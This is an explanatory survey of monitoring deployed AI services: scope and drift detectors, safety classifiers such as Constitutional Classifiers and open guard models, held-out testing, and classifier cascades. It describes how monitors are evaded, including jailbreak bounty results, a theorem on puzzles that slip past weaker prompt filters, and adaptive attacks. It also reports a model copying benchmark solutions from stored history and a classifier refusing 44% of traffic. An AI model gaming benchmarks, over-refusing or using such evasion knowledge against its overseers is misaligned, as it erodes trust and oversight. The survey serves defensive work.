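Researchers compare inputs with what is normal for the service instead of with the training data. A scope detector flags questions outside the service's purpose, such as one about a horse. A drift detector compares recent traffic with past traffic, and might raise an alarm when a new weight-loss drug brings in hundreds of unfamiliar questions. A third detector monitors an agent's behaviour, and might flag a stock-ordering agent that starts opening customers' records. Past questions can still serve as a reference after the service replaces its model, but past behaviour may not, because a new model can do the same job in different steps.

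### Perplexity and likelihood ratios

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

If the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.8. If the tokens of a garbled string have probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.001, the perplexity is 316. A small separate model can compute perplexity, so a filter that blocks high-perplexity text is black-box. It may also block misspelt drug names or text in languages that the small model handles badly. Filters that flag odd text miss harmful requests written fluently.

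Low likelihood is also a poor sign that a customer has gone off the service's topic. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used newsgroup posts as normal data and sentences from film reviews as outliers. The raw likelihood under a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8%, so nearly every outlier was more probable than nearly every normal post. This is probably mostly because the posts were longer, and each extra token lowers a text's likelihood. Perplexity corrects for length, but a well-written sentence on the wrong topic can still have a low perplexity.

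They correct for this by dividing the text's likelihood under a pretrained model by its likelihood under a copy fine-tuned on the service's own data. Normal data can't show how probable an input is among outliers, so they estimate this with the pretrained model, assuming that outliers are ordinary human language. If the horse question has a likelihood of 10⁻³⁰ under the pretrained model and 10⁻³² under the fine-tuned one, the ratio is 100. A question about ibuprofen might have likelihoods of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁵, for a ratio of 0.00001. Unusual words lower both likelihoods, so much of their effect cancels out.

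With the same Llama model, the ratio had an AUROC of 100.0% on the film reviews and on two other outlier sets. These tests were easy, since an earlier method based on distances between embeddings had reached 99% or more on all three. Customers' questions are harder because they are short, so Zhang, Xiao and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer first and then score the question and answer together. The answer helps to reveal that a question is out of scope. For example, when someone asked a model fine-tuned for mathematics whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it started calculating the percentage of states that have them.

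The ratio is black-box if the chain computes it with its own pair of open models. If the guarded model is one of the pair, the chain needs that model's token probabilities, so the method is grey-box.

### Distances between embeddings

A black-box scope detector can also embed each question with a separate encoder, then measure how far that embedding is from those of past questions. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) instead took the embeddings from inside the language model, which requires white-box access. They tested Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

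In the easy test, the normal inputs were film reviews and the outliers came from unrelated datasets. The harder tests used customer queries about banking or travel. In each field, half the query types counted as normal and the rest as outliers, so a detector might have to accept requests for transfers and reject questions about balances. The table gives results for cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings.

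| Model | Film reviews, AUROC | Banking, AUROC | Banking, FPR95 | Travel, AUROC | Travel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 99% | 89% | 59% | 89% | 74% |
| 13B | 99% | 90% | 51% | 92% | 73% |
| 30B | 99% | 91% | 42% | 93% | 52% |
| 65B | 99% | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |
| 7B, fine-tuned on the normal queries | 99% | 96% | 15% | 98% | 5% |

Larger models helped only in the harder tests, where a fine-tuned 7B model did at least as well as an untuned model nine times its size. MSP scored much lower before fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 72% on banking for the 7B model. Fine-tuning raised this to 94%. MSP relies on the probability of the first token of each class name, and an untuned model often doesn't answer with a class name.

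The study also included RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that could serve as a separate encoder. Without fine-tuning, its cosine distance reached 92% on the film reviews. On banking it reached only 79%, even after fine-tuning, and it often confused questions about bills with questions about account balances. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places almost all sentences in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity between two banking queries averaged 0.999, compared with 0.55 for LLaMA-7B, so the angle carries little information.

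Methods that use a model's internals also need maintenance. When Liu, Zhan and colleagues stored LLaMA-7B's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, the detection AUROC on film reviews fell from 99% to 96%. A provider could make such a change to save memory without calling it a new model.

### Detecting drift in a stream of prompts

A drift detector needs more than one prompt to tell that traffic has changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured how long detection takes for four safety classifiers, which score prompts for harmfulness. The main detector used only those scores.

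The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. For every possible cut-off, it finds the share of scores in each set that fall below it. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. If 95% of the earlier scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35. Leong set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest KS statistics reached in 50 streams of harmless prompts.

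Each of the 800 test runs consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish, or public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Every run eventually triggered an alarm. In 694 runs (87%), the alarm came after the change of source, and a matching run without the change triggered none. The other 106 had a false alarm before the change, in the matching run, or in both.

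The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one, but it depended heavily on the classifier. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a much larger one, so a team that replaces its safety classifier can't assume the delay will stay the same.

False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. Each stream had 500 prompts, so a service that receives 10,000 questions a day would process the equivalent of 20 streams daily. If false alarms were independent across streams, the chance of at least one per day would be 33% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. The measured rates may be too low, because the prompts in the unchanged streams overlapped with those used to set the thresholds.

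When Leong added harmless programming questions, creative writing and long conversations to the stream for DeBERTa, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The chain would also need its threshold reset, but this requires only typical traffic and no individual labels.

The short delays come from an abrupt change, in which harmful prompts almost entirely replaced harmless ones. A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts high scores, so, as Leong acknowledges, an alarm doesn't mean that its accuracy has fallen. In one condition, the software also cut every text to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text from 200 of the 300 changed prompts. The detector still raised alarms, after 25 to 47 prompts on average.

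Smaller changes take longer to detect. In a simulation, about 20% of the prompts had to change for the KS detector to catch 80% of the streams, and detection took about 365 prompts. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, worked with only 4% changed but took about 930 prompts. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because it was close to 100% in one experiment and about 7% in another.

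### An attempted conformal repair

After an alarm, Leong tried to restore conformal coverage to its 90% target by reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the new traffic, as Tibshirani and colleagues had proposed for covariate shift. The prediction set could contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither, and the system abstained unless it contained exactly one. On paraphrased requests, coverage for the classifier Llama Guard fell from 89% to about 17%, and reweighting recovered less than 2 points. For DeBERTa, coverage fell from 91% to 40%, and reweighting raised it to 79%.

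The weights came from a logistic regression trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so with only a few hundred prompts the regression separated the two groups perfectly. It gave every calibration example the lowest permitted weight, and because the weights were equal, they left the calibration almost unchanged. They also produced an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

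Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained, and a prediction set that contains both labels always counts as correct. The calibration examples were also all harmless, while the new ones all counted as harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a classifier scores harmful ones, so a team would still need new labels to check whether the correction worked.

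### Baselines for an agent's actions

*TraceAegis* (2025) builds its baseline solely from a record of the tools an agent used, with their inputs and outputs. A company can collect this record at its network gateway. The method is therefore black-box and doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a provider may keep confidential.

General-purpose outlier detectors do badly on records of multi-step runs. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) averaged the embeddings of each run's steps and tried three standard detectors. The anomalies were runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, such as closing the music app halfway through a task about music. The best detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.69 out of 1. The other two scored 0.53 and 0.55, below the 0.63 that flagging every run would have scored. Averaging dilutes a single odd step among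 the normal ones. A network trained on normal sequences and on matching plans to tasks scored 0.92.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for runs in which a customer-service agent failed without any error message. Their main detector, which needs white-box access, measures how many standard deviations each step's activations lie from the average in successful runs, and scores the run by its most unusual step. The table compares this detector with other signals on 660 runs with simulated airline and retail customers.

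| Signal | Access | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | White-box | 79% |
| Number of steps | Black-box | 72% |
| Length of the transcript | Black-box | 64% |
| Distance between text embeddings | Black-box | 55% |
| Another language model's verdict | Black-box | 43% |

Counting steps worked better than embedding the text. The text detector also depended on who wrote the customer's messages. On another set of runs, its AUROC fell from 80.5% to 54.7% when an open model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer, even though the agent stayed the same. The activation detector's AUROC rose from 78.1% to 81.0%. A black-box baseline can therefore fail because the users have changed, as might happen if customers began letting AI assistants write their questions.

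Even the activation detector was weak at detecting failures in runs without any tool error, where its AUROC was 62%. The agent succeeded in only 64 of the 660 runs, which left few examples of normal behaviour.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) summarises each action, embeds the summaries with a separate model, and shows a human reviewer the actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, so replacing a model can provide a useful comparison. On Commit0, a programming benchmark, the method revealed that one model was copying solutions from the project's stored history. After the maintainers removed that history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

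In three tests, reviewers who followed Hodoscope's order would have reached a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. The pharmacy could use Hodoscope to compare a new agent with the old one before switching, but the comparison would show no difference if both agents misbehaved equally often.

### Rare and harmful are different properties

Zhong and colleagues point out that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy. Many distinctive questions are legitimate too. Suppose the pharmacy's 10,000 daily questions divide as follows.

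| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,600, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food | 40, such as how to get antibiotics without a prescription |
| Rare | 350, such as how to store insulin on a sailing trip | 10, such as how to drug someone secretly |

A perfect detector of rare questions would flag 360 questions, of which only 10, or 3%, would be harmful. It would miss 40 of the 50 harmful questions. A classifier trained to recognise harm should flag the harmful questions, whether they are rare or common.

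Many agent benchmarks don't test for harm. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 63,484 agent runs, half of them anomalous. The anomalies were failed tasks, wasted steps, and runs that continued when the agent should have stopped. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these examples caught 82% of the anomalies, up from 69% before fine-tuning. Because the model learned what counts as an anomaly from labelled examples, this result doesn't show that it would notice a new kind.

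On a roughly balanced test, Advani's trained network had a precision of 94% and a recall of 91%, which implies that it flagged about 5% of normal runs. At a more realistic base rate of 1 anomalous run in 100, about 16% of its flags would be correct, rather than 94%.

It is also unclear how many false alarms a detector built on the old agent's baseline would raise after the agent is replaced. Advani's network caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections of agent logs, but those collections contained no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. To find out, the pharmacy would have to run the new agent on routine orders and count how many the old detector flags.

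## Held-out tests of output monitors

Unlike an anomaly detector, an output monitor learns from examples of harm, so it works well only if those examples resemble what people send. Many published scores come from test data with the same source as the training data, and the same monitors often do much worse on data from other sources.

### How developers build a monitor

A developer starts with a written policy. The pharmacy's policy might forbid helping someone drug another person, and permit questions about maximum doses, interactions and accidental overdoses. It has to list both what is forbidden and what is permitted, because the two kinds of question share much of their vocabulary.

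The next step is to collect examples of what the policy allows and what it forbids. People can label real conversations, or a language model can write new ones based on the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two open-weight safety classifiers, describes a policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that kept the topic and the alarming words but changed the purpose. In the pharmacy example, a request for help with spiking a drink could be paired with a question about how hospitals test for spiked drinks. If "spike" and "drink" are equally common in harmful and harmless examples, the classifier can't decide by those words alone.

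The developer then fine-tunes a language model on the examples, or gives the policy to an existing model as a prompt. A prompt requires no training, but the results can depend heavily on its wording. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model four differently worded prompts for spotting instructions hidden in material such as emails. With one prompt, the model caught 11% of the hidden instructions with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and with another it caught 93% with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%.

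Finally, the developer chooses a threshold for the classifier's score. They can decide how many false alarms are acceptable, then pick the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit.

### What the monitor reads, and when

A classifier that reads only the customer's question can block it before the guarded model runs, but it has no answer to check. A monitor that reads only the reply can check what the customer would receive, but a reply such as "yes, that would be enough" means little without the question. Some monitors therefore read the whole exchange.

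A monitor that reads both the prompt and the reply can flag an exchange because the prompt is harmful, even when the reply is a refusal. This probably happened in a small experiment in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025). The wrapper replaced a reply with a refusal whenever a classifier gave the exchange at least a 50% chance of being harmful, but the same classifier still counted 45 of 50 jailbreak prompts as successful attacks. Abdulkadir warns that a classifier used to both filter replies and judge the results will have the same blind spots in each role.

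A monitor that waits for the complete reply has the most information, but the customer sees nothing until the check is done. A streaming monitor scores the reply after every token and stops it once the score passes the threshold. By then the customer may already have read something harmful. Scoring every token also gives the monitor several hundred chances to raise a false alarm in a reply of several hundred tokens.

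Long texts cause a similar problem. HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens. For longer texts, they propose checking overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window is flagged. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about four windows of 4,096 tokens. If each window has a false-positive rate of 4.3%, the rate for the whole text could be as high as 17%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

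*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of monitors that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. A non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable help with most of the many steps, so a strategy that works only now and then is much less dangerous.

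The "constitution" is a written policy that lists forbidden and permitted topics. The published example forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It permits explaining common medicines, household products and school chemistry, among dozens of other topics. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for these categories, and another model removed the refusals. The researchers then created more examples by translating and rephrasing the existing ones and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model generate further attacks.

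They fine-tuned one classifier to read inputs and another to check outputs as they stream. The output classifier learns to predict, from every opening stretch of a reply, whether the whole reply is harmful. A service can't take back a decision to stop, so the training moves gradually from the score at the current token to the highest score so far:

score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

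The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the current score is 0.2 and the highest so far is 0.7, the combined score is 0.2 at the start, 0.45 when ω reaches 0.5, and 0.7 once ω reaches 1. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the highest score from the start could be unstable.

To test a first version, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people to try. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Anthropic told them how the system worked and gave them ten harmful questions to get it to answer. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an unguarded model's typical answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five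 questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but this was because a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

This version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a product. The researchers built a second version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added many more permitted topics, set new thresholds, and narrowed the forbidden topics to chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreak techniques absent from the training data, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, the monitors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The monitors added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

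Thus one system underwent the thousands of hours of attacks, and a different one had the low overhead. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic when it used the first version's broader policy, but the participants had not attacked that system either. Refusals also rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, which would matter to a pharmacy.

Both classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier checked replies as they streamed and was fast enough in most cases. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, it stopped 117 only after harmful information had appeared.

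### Open-weight guard models in 2026

Anthropic's classifiers have no public weights, so outside researchers mostly work with guard models, which are safety classifiers that anyone can download. HaloGuard, from July 2026, uses the constitutional method but classifies only prompts. Its developers compared it with other guard models on seven public benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for four of the benchmarks and the average across all seven.

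| Guard model | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 73.5 | 70.6 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 72.1 | 80.7 | 70.8 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 74.1 | 86.3 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 66.5 | 85.0 | 65.1 | 87.7 | 84.7 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8B | 83.7 | 87.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
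| HaloGuard | 4B | 87.4 | 89.2 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

HaloGuard's training data include material from Aegis, ToxicChat and WildGuard, so three of these four benchmarks come from familiar sources. Its largest leads over the best rival are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. But it also leads by 6 points on OpenAI Moderation, which isn't among its listed training sources, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. The report gives the larger model's false-positive rate as 3.5% in the abstract but 4.7% in the results.

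Scores for the same guard model can differ widely between papers. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Its scores of 78.8 on OpenAI Moderation and 74.7 on ToxicChat are about 12 and 10 points higher than those in the table, while its score of 76.9 on Aegis 2.0 is 8 points lower. A likely cause is that Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which testers must count as either safe or unsafe. Using the *UNIGUARD* score for Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation reduces the smaller HaloGuard's lead over it from 17 points to 5.

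The GuardZoo benchmark, described in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), addresses such differences in labelling. Human annotators relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine datasets under one set of 15 harm categories, and about 35% of the unsafe examples fell into more than one category. The paper also introduces RouteGuard, which uses a router to send each conversation to specialist classifiers. It consistently outperformed single general-purpose guards. When a new threat appears, a team can add a specialist and update the router without retraining the other specialists.

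### Tests on data from unseen sources

Fomin measured how much a classifier's score depends on testing it with data from the same sources as its training data. The study combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of open language models. Unlike typical output monitors, these classifiers need white-box access and read only prompts, but researchers can apply the same test to any classifier.

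Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every test prompt comes from a dataset that also supplied training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 99.6% under cross-validation to 91.2% under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. The share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC fell by between 8 and 17 points for all four models in the main comparison.

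The drop varied greatly between datasets. On one, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7%, and on another from 94.5% to 69.1%. The Enron dataset consists of harmless business emails. The classifier flagged about 1% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it included none.

A classifier can score well on familiar sources by learning what each dataset looks like. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for these eleven, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source from the activations with 89% accuracy. The pharmacy could make the same mistake if it took harmless examples from customers' hurried messages and had a language model write the harmful ones, because the monitor might then learn to treat spelling mistakes as a sign that a message is harmless.

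In an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier became almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. They fixed this by translating harmless examples as well.

But style doesn't fully explain the gap. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, where the source doesn't reveal the label. Fomin identified 14 features that depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed AUROC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard remedies changed overall accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. One remedy removed the directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. This raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, so those directions probably carry information about harm as well as style.

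Classifiers that read only text have the same weakness. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, a small classifier that also marks the words behind its decision. Its largest version, with 304 million parameters, was trained on WildGuardMix and had an F1 of 87.7 on that dataset's test set, but only 81.6 on Aegis 2.0 and 61.7 on ToxicChat.

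The choice of training data also affected false alarms. XSTest includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one asking how to kill (stop) a Python process. The same LEG network flagged 1.6% of these prompts when trained on WildGuardMix and 22% when trained on Aegis 2.0.

A team can run Fomin's test on its own monitor by collecting examples from several sources and holding out each source in turn. This requires retraining the monitor for every source, which takes minutes for a linear classifier but may be too expensive for a large fine-tuned model. A cheaper check is to label a few hundred of the service's own conversations and use them only for testing.

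### New topics and new formats

A monitor may also have to detect kinds of harm that its training data didn't cover. Islam and Surdeanu removed four topics from the training data of a smaller LEG model, then tested the model on those topics.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
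| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Requests for help with violence or fraud probably resemble other harmful requests that remained in the training data. A request for the full text of a novel contains nothing alarming, so a classifier has to learn that the policy forbids it. Many pharmacy-specific rules are like this. A customer's request for a second repeat of a prescription may sound ordinary, and nothing in it would lead a general guard model to flag it.

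Changing the format can affect a guard model's performance more than changing the topic. Pham and colleagues tested guard models on logs of agents' actions and on two benchmarks that require the guard to apply a policy supplied with the input. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard model | Built for | Agent logs (ATBench) | Supplied policies (PolicyGuardBench) | Supplied policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
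| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | Prompts and replies | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG, 4B | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard, 4B | User-written policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The two guards for prompts and replies failed almost completely on agent logs. If the pharmacy's service began ordering stock as well as answering questions, a monitor that had worked well on conversations might miss nearly everything, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

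To build UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public datasets and rewrote each as a conversation, an agent log and a log of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard to give the versions of each case similar internal representations. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while its scores on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points on average. The training data included synthetic agent logs, so ATBench tested it on a new log format rather than a wholly new kind of input. The F1 of 66.4 may also be less impressive than it looks, because a guard that flagged every log would score 67 on a test where half the logs are unsafe.

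UniGuard's confidence scores improved too. On ATBench, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49 to 8 percentage points. This matters if a service acts on confident verdicts automatically and sends the rest to a person or a second monitor.

### Can a weaker monitor guard a stronger model?

A service runs its monitor on every message, so the monitor usually has to be smaller than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on using such monitors to filter prompts, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that nobody can read without a set amount of computing time. The proof constructs a language model that has enough time to solve a puzzle in its prompt, and solving it can lead the model to produce harmful output. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so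 it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, though according to the paper the constructed model may behave in a contrived way. The theorem applies only to filters that read prompts and run significantly faster than the model. It doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, but running one roughly doubles the computing bill. A monitor that reads replies doesn't have to predict how the model will respond to a prompt, though it can still miss harm that isn't visible in the reply's text.

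*Constitutional Classifiers* predates the theorem by six months and doesn't answer it directly, but its results support a practical reply. The second version used a smaller model to guard a larger one and still stopped most attacks in the automated tests. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. A developer who releases a stronger model can therefore build the next monitor from a stronger model too. To cover a new threat, the developer can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the guarded model. A pharmacy that downloads a guard model gets these improvements only if it retrains or replaces the guard.

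A monitor can also be useful without stopping every attack. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step has to succeed. They assume that a non-expert completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. An attacker with an unguarded model would complete ten steps 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Based on the most successful participant, they assume that an attacker facing the monitors gets full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. That attacker would complete each step 77% of the time and all ten 7% of the time. For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the monitors reduce the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, and they acknowledge that real users could probably recover from some errors.

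Attackers who adapted their methods have bypassed twelve recent defences, according to a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that Fomin cites, so it is uncertain how much protection remains against a determined attacker. Sharma and colleagues expect further testing to reveal weaknesses in their system as well, and recommend using other defences alongside it, including quick repairs when someone finds a new jailbreak.

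The argument from many steps also depends on the kind of harm. It works for a weapon that takes dozens of correct answers to build, but in the pharmacy a single reply with a fatal dose can kill someone, so each reply the monitor misses matters much more.

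## Cost and error measurements of classifier cascades

Running a large output monitor on every message takes a lot of computing. A cascade takes less, because a classifier that needs little computing screens every message first, and the large monitor runs only on the messages it flags. How much harm the cascade catches depends heavily on the first classifier, because nothing checks the messages it clears.

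### A cheap stage that rejects most inputs

Cascades became well known through face detection. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, searched photographs by examining a huge number of small windows, almost none of which contained a face. Their first stage uses two features, each comparing the brightness of neighbouring areas such as the eyes and cheeks, and takes about 60 processor instructions per window. They set its threshold low enough to keep every face in a validation set. At that threshold, it also kept 40% of the windows without a face, and the other 60% got no further processing.

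Later stages use more features but receive fewer windows. The full detector has 38 stages and over 6,000 features, but it computed an average of 10 features per window on a test set of 75 million windows.

A stage trained only to minimize errors would fail, because it could reject every window and almost always be right. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones therefore train each stage for a very high detection rate and tolerate a fair number of false positives.

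### Recall, false positives and expected cost

In a journal article on the same detector, Viola and Jones give formulas for a cascade's errors and cost. Suppose that stage i has recall dᵢ and false-positive rate fᵢ, costs cᵢ per input, and passes on a share pᵢ of its inputs. All these rates apply only to the inputs that reach the stage. With K stages,

recall = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

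expected cost = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

Ten stages that each have 99% recall and a 30% false-positive rate give a combined recall of 90% and about 6 false positives per million. Viola and Jones also compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The accuracy was about the same, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

Suppose the pharmacy's first stage costs 1 unit per message, catches 98% of harmful messages and flags 5% of all traffic. The second stage costs 20 units per message and catches 95% of the harmful messages it receives. The expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per message, compared with 20 for running the second stage on everything. The recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, 98 of them reach the second stage, which catches 93. The second stage also receives about 49,900 harmless messages, and if it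 flags 2% of those, the pharmacy gets about 1,000 false alarms.

The first stage now uses 1 of the 2 units. Reducing that to zero would save 1 unit, while halving the share of flagged messages would save half a unit.

Monitoring long conversations can take far more compute than these figures suggest. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor rereads the whole history after each message, the number of tokens it processes grows quadratically with the length of the conversation. With 100 messages of 200 tokens each, reading each message once takes 20,000 tokens, while rereading the history every time takes about a million.

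### Deferral rules

A deferral rule decides whether an input goes on to the next model. The simplest rule passes on every input for which the first model's confidence is below a threshold. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule also depends on the second model. It defers an input x when

P(model 2 is right on x) − P(model 1 is right on x) > c,

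where c is the cost of running the second model, measured in errors.

For example, a small pill classifier might have a 60% chance of naming one tablet correctly, and a large classifier a 95% chance. For a badly blurred photograph of another tablet, the chances might be 40% and 45%. A confidence rule would send the blurred photograph to the large classifier first, even though this raises the chance of a correct answer by only 5 points, compared with 35 points for the first tablet.

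The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer to the second model if it ranks inputs in the same order as the difference in accuracy between the two models. This happens if the second model is equally accurate on every input. Chow's rule for abstention covers the special case in which an expert who is always right takes the place of the second model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the confidence rule should do worse, all with image classifiers. In one, the second model was a specialist trained mostly on dogs, and the rule sent it pictures of other things. In another, some classes had random labels in training, so the second model did no better on them than the first. In the third, the models had seen few training examples of some classes that were common in the test. In all three, the confidence rule did worse than a small network that used the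 first model's probabilities to predict what the second would add. The network gained little when both models were good generalists, and in one experiment it overfitted its training data.

A learned deferral rule can go wrong when a team replaces only the second model. A confidence rule is less sensitive to that change because it uses only the second model's price.

### Cascades that save money

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades to paid language models. At the time, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens, about 150 times as much as GPT-J, a small open model. The system sends each question to a cheap model first, and a separate small network uses the question and answer to estimate whether the answer is right. If the score is too low, the system sends the question to the next model.

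To predict gold prices from news headlines, the system learned to accept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96, then J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37, and otherwise to call GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate. Accuracy could improve because on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model such as GPT-J was right. Chen and colleagues report savings of up to 98% at the same accuracy as the best single model.

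These savings are specific to the models and prices of March 2023. The method still applies to new models, but a buyer needs labelled questions to relearn the order of the models and the thresholds.

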